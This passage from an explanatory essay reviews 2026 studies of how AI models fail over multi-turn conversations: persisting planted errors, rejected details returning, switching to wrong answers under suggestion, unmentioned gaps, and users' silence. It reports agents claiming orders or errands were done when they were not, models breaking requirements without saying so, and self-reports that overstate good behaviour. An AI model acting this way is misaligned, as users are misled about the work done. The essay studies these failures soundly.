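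Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether a planted error would persist. Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, received one record per message and had to begin each reply with the number of records so far. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 replies. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's past replies and let the conversation continue. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high almost 20 replies later. In a second set of 20 runs, Serval put a reminder of the correct count before each later message, and the model returned to the right number within two replies.

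In the formula, the chance of recovery was close to zero without outside help and close to 100% with it. The model still added one correctly, but it was adding to a wrong number, much as Maya's assistant kept sorting flats by wrong travel times.

When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, without planting any numbers, the model miscounted in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. This is weak evidence about ordinary assistants, because it comes from one small model and an artificial task. A running count is also unusually easy to disrupt, because adding one to the count in the previous reply is much easier than recounting a hundred records.

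### Rejected details that come back

Details that a user has explicitly withdrawn can also persist. Chen and colleagues collected tasks that a model solved in an uninterrupted conversation but got wrong after the user proposed a change and then accepted or rejected it. They searched the wrong answers for the requirement that no longer applied.

When a change was rejected, the rejected detail appeared in 446 of 748 new wrong answers (59.63%). When a change was accepted, the old requirement appeared in 201 of 649 (30.97%). The figures cover ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

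In one example, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user proposes raising Jairus's pay to $0.90 and then writes "That revision does not work for me." His pay therefore stays at $0.80 and he earns $6 more than Jenny, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 and answered $8. In another example, Greta puts half of her $2,400 paycheck into retirement savings and spends 20% of the paycheck on her car. The user changes the 20% to 21% and confirms the change. Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20% and reported that $720 remained instead of $696.

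The mistake is clear in both examples, but the percentages are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues used an automatic check that searched the whole response for the outdated detail, including explanations and code comments. It would still count a response that mentioned the rejected $0.90 only to set it aside, and then went wrong for another reason. The researchers also don't report how often outdated details appear in correct answers. If they appeared in half of those too, the 59.63% would mean little. The rate may be higher for rejected details partly because the user mentioned them more recently than the original ones.

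When a user makes repeated proposals, the first causes most of the loss in accuracy. Four of the less powerful models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 26B) averaged 47.58% accuracy with no interruption, 32.19% after one proposal and rejection, 27.08% after two, 25.87% after three and 26.81% after four. This suggests that each round of confusion did not make the next one worse, since the losses would then have grown. Perhaps the tasks the models still solved were easy enough that the user's proposals didn't matter.

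Further discussion didn't help the models recover either. In the same four models, four rounds of neutral questions after a rejection lowered accuracy by another 2.72 points.

### Misread intentions

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* argues instead that models can still do the task but misread what the user wants. On this view, an early guess is reasonable. Developers train models to be helpful, which discourages them from asking endless questions, so a model fills the gaps in a request with whatever a typical user would probably mean. The problem starts when the user's next message doesn't mention the guess, as when Maya went on to her dog without commenting on the parking. A model may take this as approval when the user simply hasn't noticed the guess. The simulated users in the sharded test make this problem worse because they don't correct wrong guesses.

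The paper expresses the idea as

$$P(R \mid C)=\sum_{I}P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C),$$

where $C$ is the conversation, $R$ a possible reply and $I$ a possible intention of the user. $P(I \mid C)$ describes what the model takes the user to want, and $P(R \mid I)$ describes how it carries out a task once the intention is clear. The paper's claim is that the first gets worse over several turns while the second stays much the same.

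*Intent Mismatch* also argues that larger models can't close the gap, because users leave out information that no model could recover. That may be true in Maya's case, but not in the sharded test, where the user has supplied every detail by the end. The paper cites as evidence a constant loss of about 60% across models of different sizes, but 60% is roughly the share of the original score that the models kept.

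The paper's experiment is more persuasive than this argument. The researchers put a second language model, called a *mediator*, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant answers. It follows a short list of rules that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. The researchers used five tasks of each kind for the comparison and left them out of the test.

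The scores below are averages over code, databases, tool calls and maths. The paper reports an average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with a single message, but its scores in the four areas average 91.1.

| Model | Single message | Several turns | Several turns with mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

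The assistant is the same model with and without the mediator, so more than half of the lost accuracy can't be due to an inability to do the tasks. Simple forgetting doesn't explain much of the loss either, at least for GPT-4o-mini. A plain summary of the conversation raised its score only to 54.7, and a memory system that retrieved stored facts raised it to 56.5.

But the experiment doesn't show that misread intent is the cause. One of the paper's example rules for the mediator is to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The assistant then receives a clear request and none of its own earlier answers, and either change could explain the improvement. To separate them, one could give the assistant the rewritten request with its old replies, or delete the old replies and leave the user's messages unchanged. In the chat log Huang and colleagues describe, deleting the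 old answer was enough to fix the bug in the t-SNE code. Old replies can therefore do harm even when the request is clear, although one example doesn't show how often.

The mediator also leaves much of the loss unexplained. On database tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 96.3 with a single message, 49.4 over several turns and only 64.5 with the mediator. The mediator may itself have misread some conversations.

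Passive users can't be the whole explanation either. An objection from Maya would probably have improved her assistant's chance of recovery, but the user in the problem about Jairus objected clearly and immediately, and GPT-5.6 Luna still used the rejected figure.

### Suggestions that displace a correct answer

A user's suggestion can also introduce an error after the model has answered correctly. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions from medical exams and published clinical cases. In the first turn, the model chose between the correct answer and a wrong one. If it chose correctly, each later message offered another wrong answer and asked whether the model wanted to stick or switch, until the wrong answers ran out. The messages gave no reason to switch and did not claim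 that the new answer was right. A single switch counted as a failure, so the models had no chance to recover.

GPT-5.2 mostly kept to its correct answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 90.5% when it saw all the options at once and 89.8% when they came one at a time. On the clinical cases, its score fell from 78.5% to 76.2%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 85.5% to 80.0% on the exam and from 69.2% to 52.5% on the cases.

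Across all 17 models, the average score on the licensing exam fell by 16.4 points, but three Qwen3 models account for most of the drop. Without them, the average fall is about 7.5 points. The three have 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, yet all finished at about 6%, which suggests that something in the test was unsuited to these models.

Models held out less often when every suggestion was wrong. Guo and colleagues removed the correct answer from the options and made "none of the above" the right choice. GPT-5.2 kept to this choice through all the suggestions on 69.5% of the licensing questions and 49.0% of the clinical cases. It is hard to tell how much the conversation contributed to the failures, because the paper's baseline appears to be accuracy on the original questions, which included a correct answer. A patient who wrongly worries about one illness after another puts an assistant in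 a similar position, though real patients would describe their worries in their own words and might argue for them.

To recover from an error, a model also has to switch answers. After a model had rejected one wrong answer, Guo and colleagues offered it either the correct answer or another wrong one. On one set of questions, GPT-5.2 accepted the correct answer 92.9% of the time and a wrong one 20.1% of the time. GPT-4o accepted the correct answer 94.4% of the time and a wrong one 53.0% of the time. Qwen3-32B accepted both at the same rate, 47.2%.

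The recovery formula lets $r$ and $e$ vary independently, but a model that accepts whatever the user suggests will raise both. Maya could correct such an assistant by telling it that she takes the bus, but she could mislead it just as easily by giving it the wrong journey time.

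## How an assistant finishes with gaps it does not mention

An assistant may never ask about something important, forget a requirement, or stop before the work is finished. The user can deal with any of these gaps if the assistant mentions it in the last message, but often the assistant doesn't.

### Five routes to an unmentioned gap

Maya's search for a flat can illustrate five ways this happens. The last example supposes that her assistant can also send emails.

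| Route | Example | What an honest closing message would contain |
|---|---|---|
| A question never asked | The assistant never asks when Maya starts her job, and Mill Lane is free only a month later. | "I haven't compared move-in dates. When do you need to move?" |
| A silent assumption | The assistant gives driving times and mentions easy parking, although Maya has no car. | "The journey times assume that you'll drive. I haven't checked the bus." |
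| A dropped requirement | The assistant recommends Mill Lane without returning to the question of the dog. | "The listing doesn't mention pets, so ask the agent about your dog first." |
| Requested content left out | Maya asks for a table of rents, journey times and council tax, and the table has no council tax column. | "I left out council tax because the listings don't give it." |
| Unfinished work reported as done | Maya asks for emails to three letting agents. One email fails, and the assistant replies that it has contacted all three. | "I emailed two agents. The third email failed, so you still need to contact that one." |

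A question the assistant never considers can be harder to spot than a silent assumption. Maya could notice the guess about the car because it shows up in the answer as a remark about parking. If the assistant never considers move-in dates, the answer contains nothing about them for her to question.

Some of these gaps are also easier to find than others. The dog, the request for council tax and the failed email are all in the context, so the assistant could find them by comparing its answer with the conversation. Maya's start date and means of transport are not in the context, so the assistant has to work out what someone in her position needs to know before it can notice that they matter. It should mention only the gaps that could change her choice, because she would stop reading if it listed everything it doesn't know about a flat.

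### What models do when information is missing

*AgentHabit* tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks from 17 areas of life and work, with each model doing every task three times. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user and could ask for up to two revisions. Qwen3.8-27B then read all 4,644 conversations and labelled what the assistant had done. Where information was missing, it used the categories described earlier: questions, flagged assumptions, unflagged assumptions and unexplained omissions.

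The assistant flagged its assumptions in 35.5% of the conversations where something necessary was missing, averaged over 14 of the models. The other 64.5% include every conversation in which it asked for what was missing, so it didn't guess silently in all of them.

The model families differed clearly. The GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, with exceptions among the smaller ones. The Qwen 3.7 models and Google's models (Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of Gemma 4) often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. The researchers illustrate the problem with a case much like Maya's, in which someone who relies on public transport books accommodation from a travel plan and then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

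Unexplained omissions seem to be much rarer as a first response. They made up 1.6% of the labels for both Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B, the lowest share of any response to missing information. When these models lack a fact, they usually write something anyway. Instructing them to leave out whatever depended on a missing detail, without explaining why, raised the share to 11.6% for the 31B model but did not change it for the 12B model.

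Sometimes the information is complete but the requirements can't all be met. If no flat in Maya's price range were within 30 minutes of the hospital, an honest assistant would tell her and offer the nearest alternatives. In *AgentHabit*, assistants explained such a conflict and offered an alternative in 42.8% of cases, averaged over the same 14 models. The larger GPT and Claude models generally did this. The Qwen models, and especially Google's models, more often gave an answer that broke or changed a requirement without making that clear. Such a model might offer Maya a flat 40 minutes away as if it met her limit.

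Assistants also commonly dropped requirements. In 27.4% of conversations where a requirement should have carried over to a later answer, the assistant applied it in some answers but not in others. This includes cases where the assistant fixed the user's latest complaint but dropped an earlier requirement. It excludes cases where the user reminded the assistant and it kept to the requirement from then on.

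Some labels are hard to decide. Three people labelled 17 of the conversations, and all three agreed only 47.3% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B matched the majority label in 83.5% of the cases that had one. The broad contrast between model families is probably reliable, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

### When the task passes but a need remains

Benchmarks usually check whether the assistant did the task. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) also checked whether it gave the user the kind of help they had asked for. They tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, on 806 tasks in health, coding, maths, finance, customer service and travel. Simulated users with different wishes brought the same task to each assistant. For instance, one programmer might want plain language, while another wants to see examples first.

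The researchers scored the task and the user's needs separately. They scored the task by whether the program passed its tests. Each need scored 1 if the assistant met it, 0.5 if it partly met it and 0 if it did not. The researchers counted a need only if the user had expressed it and the assistant had had a chance to respond.

Of the 4,594 coding conversations that produced a passing program and were also scored on the user's needs, 2,014 (43.8%) left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. The share was 22.3% for a simulated professional who wanted detailed, typed code, but 66.7% for the user who wanted plain language and 64.9% for the one who wanted examples first. A passing test was therefore weaker evidence that the assistant had met the user's wishes when those wishes were less technical.

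The models' average scores for meeting needs look much better, ranging from 83.3 to 96.5 out of 100 in coding. Both results can be true because a user can have several needs in one conversation. An assistant that meets four out of five scores 80, but its user still lacks something they asked for.

The 43.8% is better read as an upper limit on how often the assistant left an expressed need unmet without saying so. It includes needs that the assistant partly met, and the researchers did not record whether it admitted the gap. Some failures were also errors rather than omissions. In one conversation, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program and worked through an example with the right answer, but it wrongly explained what one step of the calculation did, and that step was what the user wanted to understand.

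The gap between completing the task and meeting the customer's needs was widest in customer service. One type of simulated customer doubted a fact and asked the assistant to check it against the account or order record. Assistants completed the task most often for these customers, with an average score of 78.7, but scored only 37.1 for meeting their needs. An assistant could finish the request without checking the fact, and a customer who then received a confirmation could easily assume it had been checked.

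Tasks can also pass because the assistant ignored a requirement. A simulated traveller asked Gemini 3.7 to keep a rental car provisional, but the model recorded it as chosen. It received full credit for the task and none for meeting the user's needs. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation before recording the same choice and received full credit for both.

### Questions the assistant never asks

The health tasks are the clearest example of an assistant answering every request without looking for what the user left out. The simulated patient has medical facts that it may not volunteer. Deng and colleagues separately measured how many of the expected lines of inquiry the conversation covered and whether the assistant met the needs the patient expressed.

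| Model | Expected inquiries covered | Expressed needs met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 39.7 | 96.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.9 | 91.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62.3 | 80.1 |

MiniMax M3 had the best coverage of the 20 models, but it still missed more than a third of what the criteria required. GPT-6 Sol missed more than half, even though it met almost every need that its patients expressed.

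GPT-6 Sol discussed the same case with two different patients. One was private, short of time and new to medical matters, and asked to focus on next steps. The other was well informed and forthcoming. The assistant received full credit for meeting both patients' needs, but it covered 26.9% of the expected inquiries with the first and 69.2% with the second. The first patient got the short consultation they wanted and had little reason to suspect how much the assistant had left out.

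All 20 assistants covered more with the informed patient than with the hurried one, by an average of 7.1 points on matched cases. Assistants also learned more of the informed patient's medical facts, with a gap of 15.9 points. In a case with Claude Opus, the informed patient volunteered examination findings, blood tests and MRI results that the hurried patient never disclosed, and coverage was 90, compared with 55 for the hurried patient. The people who most need an assistant to ask questions are those who don't know which facts matter, but these assistants depended heavily on what the patient volunteered. The two patients differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show whether knowledge, privacy or haste mattered most.

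These scores measure how much an assistant covers, but not how much harm its omissions could cause. Asking about an old sprain may make no difference to the advice, while asking about blood-thinning medicine could change it completely. The scores for meeting needs also deserve some caution because GPT-6 Luna did most of the grading. GPT models took the first four places on that measure across the six areas, and Luna came fourth. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favour their own output when judging.

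### Requirements the user has not stated

A good human assistant often handles requirements that nobody has stated. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests AI assistants on this with 100 tasks for five simulated professionals: a researcher, a marketer, a trainee lawyer, a pharmacist and a financier. Each has 20 sessions with the assistant, which works on shared files and can look back at earlier sessions. A task starts with a short request and has several hidden requirements, such as a file format that the user chose weeks ago. The assistant can discover every hidden requirement from the available material or by asking.

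The test records what happens to each one. The assistant may satisfy it unprompted, or ask a question that brings it out. Otherwise, the simulated user eventually has to supply it. Proactivity is the share that the assistant deals with before the user has to step in:

$$\text{proactivity} = \frac{|I_{\text{com}}| + |I_{\text{inf}}|}{|I|},$$

where $I$ is the set of hidden requirements, $I_{\text{com}}$ those the assistant satisfies unprompted and $I_{\text{inf}}$ those it brings out with a question. A second score, completeness, is the share of items on a checklist that the finished work satisfies.

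The researchers tested nine models from late 2025 and early 2026. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity, at 67.0%, so even with the most proactive model, the user had to supply about a third of the hidden requirements. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 43.1%, but its completeness was 61.6%, not far below the top score of 67.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.5 often waited for the user to explain what was needed, but could then do much of the work.

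The difference between completeness and proactivity was largest when the simulated users were preparing legal matters to hand over to someone else. Completeness averaged 84.1%, while proactivity averaged only 38.1%. The assistants usually drafted the document the user requested, but left the user to raise missing materials, obstacles and follow-up actions. A real trainee who didn't know to raise them would have had a polished document, but the matter wouldn't have been ready to hand over.

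The completeness scores come from sessions with an unusually helpful simulated user, who supplies whatever the assistant missed until every hidden requirement has come out. Even with this help, no model satisfied more than about two thirds of the checklist. Real users may not know about a requirement, or may leave as soon as they have a document that looks finished. GPT-5.4 also played the user and graded the open-ended parts, although outside checks disagreed with fewer than 4% of the judgments.

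### Errands that only look finished

Gaps are harder to detect when an assistant acts out of the user's sight. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that send emails, shop and make bookings. The researchers work for Wajo, which sells one of these assistants, Fo. They built a simulated world of businesses with websites, inboxes and phone lines, and compared Fo with three models that had the same tools but only a one-sentence instruction to act for the user. They also tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant.

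Grading starts with the businesses' records and the mailboxes. If an assistant says it booked a table, the errand counts as complete only if the restaurant has the booking. The researchers ran 104 errands three times each. They counted false or unsourced claims on a separate set of eight tasks.

| System | Errands completed | Completed in all three runs | Runs with a false or unsourced claim |
|---|---|---|---|
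| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 38% | 7 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 57% | 4 of 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 40% | 5 of 22 |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 22% | 4 of 23 |
| Fo | 71% | 62% | 0 of 20 |

In some of the incomplete errands, the user could see that the job was unfinished because the assistant asked a needless question or handed the job to a person. In others, the assistant only appeared to follow through. When a user put off a decision until after the weekend, the plain models just replied, or offered a reminder without setting one. A user who read the reply on Friday would see nothing wrong until the deadline passed without a reminder.

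The last column comes closest to measuring work reported as done when it wasn't. It includes nonexistent orders that the assistant reported as placed, but also invented facts and facts about the wrong person. The three plain models made such a claim in 16 of 67 runs, about 24%. Each system had too few runs for a ranking. Four such runs in 22 are compatible with a true rate as high as 37%, and even Fo's zero in 20 is compatible with 14%. Olieslagers and colleagues also cite a separate study in which OpenClaw agents reported tasks as done, contrary to the system's own records.

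Late disclosure is a milder problem. When shipping pushed a purchase over the user's budget, a plain model paid and reported the excess afterwards. The message was honest, but, like GPT-5.5's note about the sleeping pads, it came too late to give the user a choice.

The software around a model can also create gaps. Fo has a privacy filter that removes personal details from the model's finished messages before they are sent. In most of the messages it changed, the filter removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates or the address of a property. As a result, the recipient sometimes lacked necessary information that the model had included, although no graded outcome changed.

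The comparison is a company's test of its own product, so Fo's lead needs independent confirmation. OpenClaw had fewer tools, and the researchers have not measured how well their automatic grader agrees with people. The simulated user also made the wrong decision 11% of the time, though this rarely changed a grade. The results for the plain models are more useful here, because Wajo had no obvious reason to understate how often they made false claims.

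### Why the gaps go unmentioned

One explanation is that the assistant lacks the necessary information. *π-BENCH* tested this by removing the earlier sessions that a later task depended on. For GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points, while completeness fell by only 2.5. Access to past conversations therefore helps an assistant find hidden requirements. But even with the full history, GPT-5.4 reached 78.5% proactivity on these tasks, leaving about a fifth of the requirements for the user to supply.

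Another possibility is that models can ask questions but usually don't. *AgentHabit* tested two Gemma 4 models with and without an instruction to ask the kind of questions that Clark and Brennan regard as ordinary grounding work. Without the instruction, Gemma 4 31B asked the user for information both before and after its first full answer about 6% of the time, compared with 52.7% with it. The smaller Gemma 4 12B went from 6% to 61.6%. This is good evidence that the lack of questions is partly a default rather than an inability, at least in these two models. It doesn't show whether they asked about the facts that mattered.

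A less likely explanation is that the models cannot identify what a good assistant should do. The researchers asked 14 models to choose the option that best described their typical behaviour, and repeated each question ten times. They then compared the answers with what the models had done.

| Behaviour | Share of answers choosing it as typical | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| States its assumptions when information is missing | 62.1% | 35.5% |
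| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
| Qualifies its main conclusion | 100% | 31.3% |
| Admits its own mistake after criticism | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Keeps requirements in some later answers but not others | 67.9% | 27.4% |

The prompt asked the models for their usual behaviour, but the answers in the first four rows look more like descriptions of ideal behaviour. In the last row, though, most answers described a fault that was less common in practice. The two columns also measure different things, since a model that flags its assumptions 40% of the time could correctly call that its most typical response. Still, the models identified the open, helpful behaviour in a questionnaire much more reliably than they produced it in a conversation. Asking an assistant whether it usually mentions its assumptions is therefore a poor way to find out.

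Instructions and tools make a difference too. Fo's version without privacy and permission checks completed 5 to 21 percentage points more of the errands than the three plain models, though the smallest difference, over Claude Opus 5.5, could be due to chance. Much of the improvement came from follow-through, such as adding an open decision to a task list and setting a time to check it. The experiment tested Fo's instructions and tools together, so it can't show which part helped.

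The remaining explanations are plausible, but none of these four studies tests them directly. A model may overlook a gap because nothing in the text draws attention to it. Noticing a missing date, unlike a wrong one, requires working out what the answer should contain. Checking the answer against the request might reveal such gaps, but *AgentHabit* found no visible check of the first result in 59.6% of cases where one was possible. The model may have checked without showing it, and nobody compared how many gaps remained with and without a check.

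Training may also reward answers that look complete, as some benchmarks do. In one of the travel tasks from Deng and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna postponed a choice, as the user wanted, and met both needs the user had expressed. It scored zero under the original scoring rule because it had not recorded a choice. Gemini 3.7 earned full marks under the same rule for recording the rental car that its user wanted to keep provisional. Training a model to maximize that score would teach it to finish the task whether or not the user was ready. Deng and colleagues used the rule only to grade models, so their results don't show that any developer has trained one this way.

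Training a model on better examples may not be enough to change the habit. *AgentHabit* trained Gemma 4 12B on 258 conversations by Claude Opus 5, the model whose overall behaviour differed most from Gemma's. Afterwards, Gemma's handling of missing information was, if anything, less like Claude's, though the change could be due to chance. A larger set of examples, or examples chosen because the assistant disclosed a gap, might work better.

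## Whether users notice

When an assistant builds on a wrong guess or leaves a gap without mentioning it, often only the user can still catch the problem. Maya could have saved her search by asking why parking mattered, or what the Mill Lane listing said about dogs. Chat logs show how often people object to a bad answer, but not what they thought of the answers they didn't object to. Experiments with planted mistakes come closer to measuring what people notice, because the researchers know which mistakes are there.

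### Failures without a complaint

WildChat is a public collection of just over a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations with identifying details removed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, leaving out immediate refusals and explicit or adversarial chats. The replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the main results describe models of 2023 and 2024.

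The researchers looked for *invisible failures*, in which something goes wrong but the user doesn't overtly react. A failure counts as visible if the user corrects the assistant, complains or repeats the original request.

Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 went through each conversation turn by turn and marked which of 63 signals it contained. Fifty of the signals concern the assistant, such as a factual error or a silent assumption, and 13 concern the user, such as frustration or a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of these marks, but not the conversation itself, and labelled whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted.

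It found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. The failure was invisible in 79% of these and visible in 12%. In the other 9%, the user reacted to some problems but not others.

To check the method, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately label 10,000 conversations. The two models agreed on 94% of their decisions about failures, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the models read the conversations instead of the reports, they agreed on only 86%, with a kappa of 0.62.

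Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because both models read the same report and a mistake in it would mislead them in the same way. The marks in the reports were also less consistent than the final decisions. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the assistant, but 0.49 for factual errors and only 0.20 for silent assumptions. We can therefore be more confident about whether users corrected the assistant than about whether it made a factual error or a silent assumption. Potts and Sudhof read many conversations while developing the categories, but they don't compare the final labels with human judgments.

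They sort invisible failures into eight types, three of which resemble what happened to Maya. In a *silent mismatch*, the assistant competently answers a different question from the one the user meant, and neither side remarks on it. Maya's assistant did this when it found flats for someone who drives. In a *drift*, the conversation moves away from the user's original goal and specific requirements can get lost, as Maya's requirement about the dog did. In a *walkaway*, the conversation stops before the problem is solved, and the user doesn't say why.

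Walkaways were the most common type, followed by silent mismatches and then confident wrong answers that the user accepted. Each of the three was more common than all the visible failures combined, although one conversation can belong to several types. The models' labels agreed fairly well for walkaways (kappa 0.81) and silent mismatches (0.73) but poorly for drift (0.32), so any count of drifting conversations is unreliable.

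Visible failures were most over-represented in software development. Potts and Sudhof point out that code is easy to check and that many people who ask for it are experts. Silent mismatches were more typical of creative writing, where users get no error message when the assistant misunderstands them.

### What silence can mean

Potts and Sudhof gave the labelling model a definition that covers both users who did not catch a failure and users who did not react to it. These users look alike in a chat log, so the 79% is not the share of failures that users missed.

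The share of invisible failures is so high partly because 63% of the conversations contain only one user message. Someone who gets a bad answer and leaves never writes a second message that could show a reaction, so almost any failure in these conversations counts as invisible. In conversations where the user wrote more than once, 50% of failures were invisible. That figure better indicates how often people let a failure pass while they are still talking to the assistant, but it also includes people who left after a bad final answer.

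The most common type, the walkaway, is especially hard to interpret because the user writes nothing more. The user may have noticed that the answer was useless and given up, or may have left believing that a wrong answer was right.

*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis on how WildChat users respond to errors, describes people who almost certainly knew an answer was wrong when they left the chat. One of them asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a paragraph on *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian court case about a patient's right to refuse treatment. The model wrote that Nancy B. had been sterilized without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case, got much the same answer and left. Half a minute later, someone at the same IP address opened a new chat with the same request. This time the model described a teenage cancer patient,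 and the user replied that this was incorrect and explained what the case was about.

After two more corrections, the model gave an accurate summary. In its next paragraph, it wrote that Nancy B.'s parents had disagreed with her, although the user had already said that her family accepted her wish. The user asked for a version that didn't mention the family, without objecting to the error, and then wrote "thanks". Anyone searching the log for complaints could take this for an ordinary edit by a satisfied user.

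Another user wanted ancient Greek texts about laurels for Olympic athletes. GPT-3.5 Turbo quoted a line from the travel writer Pausanias. The user looked up the passage and said the line wasn't there, but the model repeated the quotation at greater length. The user then asked for the full text of the section, which was available online. Erdal interprets this request as a test of the model. The model produced an even longer false version, and the user left without comment.

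Both users had shown earlier in the conversation that something was wrong, so a careful labeller might have classed these failures as visible. Erdal also searched specifically for conversations in which users dealt with an error over several turns, and found 24. Because Erdal selected them this way, they show that silent awareness happens but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### Newer models

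Potts and Sudhof also tested whether newer models fail in the same way. They took 2,000 conversations, each with one question and one answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the questions again. Claude Opus 4.6 again labelled the results. The failure rate was 41.7% for the original answers and under 10% for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

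We can learn almost nothing about users from that last finding, because they wrote their questions about two years before the newer models answered them and were not there to react. The rerun also leaves out failures that take several turns to develop, such as when the assistant meets a requirement in one reply but not in the next.

The fall in failures is more informative, but its size is uncertain. The starting figure of 41.7% is hard to reconcile with the main study, where single exchanges made up 63% of the conversations. If only 41.7% of those had failed, about 98% of the longer conversations would have had to fail to produce the overall failure rate of 63%. Potts and Sudhof also argue that their method works well on WildChat because the labelling model is far more capable than the models it judges. In the rerun, Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own answers and those of its contemporaries,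 so it may have missed some mistakes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newer models, made silent assumptions in 10.0% of its answers, compared with 15.8% of the original answers. The share of answers that went ahead without a clarifying question fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, while the share that gave users more than they had asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%.

Silent assumptions fell by about a third, while failures fell by more than three quarters. Perhaps newer models still make silent assumptions often, but more of them are correct. That would help most users but leave people in unusual situations as badly off as before. The three models that marked these signals often disagreed about each one, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

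### Friction and repair in 2026

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses much newer conversations. It samples 249,834 chats on Claude's website between 25 April and 9 May 2026, covering ordinary consumer accounts but not Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The researchers, who work at Stanford University, designed labels for the conversations. To protect privacy, Anthropic had a language model apply the labels and gave the researchers only grouped results, so they never saw the conversations themselves.

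*Friction*, meaning anything in a conversation that slows the user's progress, occurred in 49.7% of the conversations studied. It includes wrong answers, misunderstandings, incomplete requests and rounds of clarification. The figure isn't a failure rate, because it can include conversations where the assistant had to ask several questions before giving an excellent answer.

The most common source of friction, found in 42.0% of the conversations that had any, was a user leaving something out and the model then misinterpreting the request. In another 18.8%, the incomplete request alone caused the friction, so missing information contributed to about 61% of the cases. The model alone caused the friction in 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted (28.5%) or made something up (8.3%).

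Users tried to deal with the friction in 78.7% of the conversations where it occurred. In about half, they corrected the assistant or supplied what was missing. In 22.3%, they reworded or repeated the request. Only 0.8% started over in the same chat, and the data can't show how many opened a new one, as the user with the court case did.

Shao and colleagues also looked at what happened next. They call friction productive if it led to clarification, better understanding or an improved answer. Direct repairs had a productive outcome 61.8% of the time, and questions that probed for a misunderstanding did so 67.1% of the time. Some specific steps did better still:

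- Challenging the model's reasoning was productive in 81.5% of cases.
- Asking for a simpler answer was productive in 80.3%.
- Correcting a factual error was productive in 76.8%.

Rewording a request without changing its content was unproductive in 19.8% of cases, and resubmitting a request after removing an image was unproductive in 40.4%.

These figures don't prove that a user who copied the successful steps would get the same results. People who correct a factual error already know the right answer, or at least that the assistant's answer is wrong, so they start from a stronger position than someone who only senses a problem. The labelling model also judged whether the conversation made progress, not whether the final answer was true, so an assistant that abandoned a correct answer under pressure could have looked cooperative.

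In the WildChat study, Potts and Sudhof found no reaction in 79% of conversations with a failure, whereas Shao and colleagues found an active response in 78.7% of conversations with friction. These results don't necessarily conflict, because looking for friction tends to pick out problems that somebody noticed. A wrong answer the user accepts may not slow the conversation, while one the user disputes almost certainly will. Some of the active responses also have nothing to do with spotting an error, such as pasting in the text of a web page that Claude couldn't open or pressing it to drop a refusal.

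In 81.5% of all conversations on Claude's website, users wrote in blunt commands, without softening language or any acknowledgment of what the assistant had produced. People who rarely comment on good answers may not comment on bad ones either, which makes their silence harder to interpret.

Users work more actively with answers as the stakes rise, but only up to a point. They took the answer without modification in 21% of the most trivial tasks and 13% of the most serious, such as contracts and regulatory filings. The share who substantially reworked it rose from 46% for trivial tasks to 60% for consequential ones, but fell to 52% for the most serious, where 21% mainly asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may be weakening where it matters most. That is possible, but users can also find mistakes by asking for explanations.

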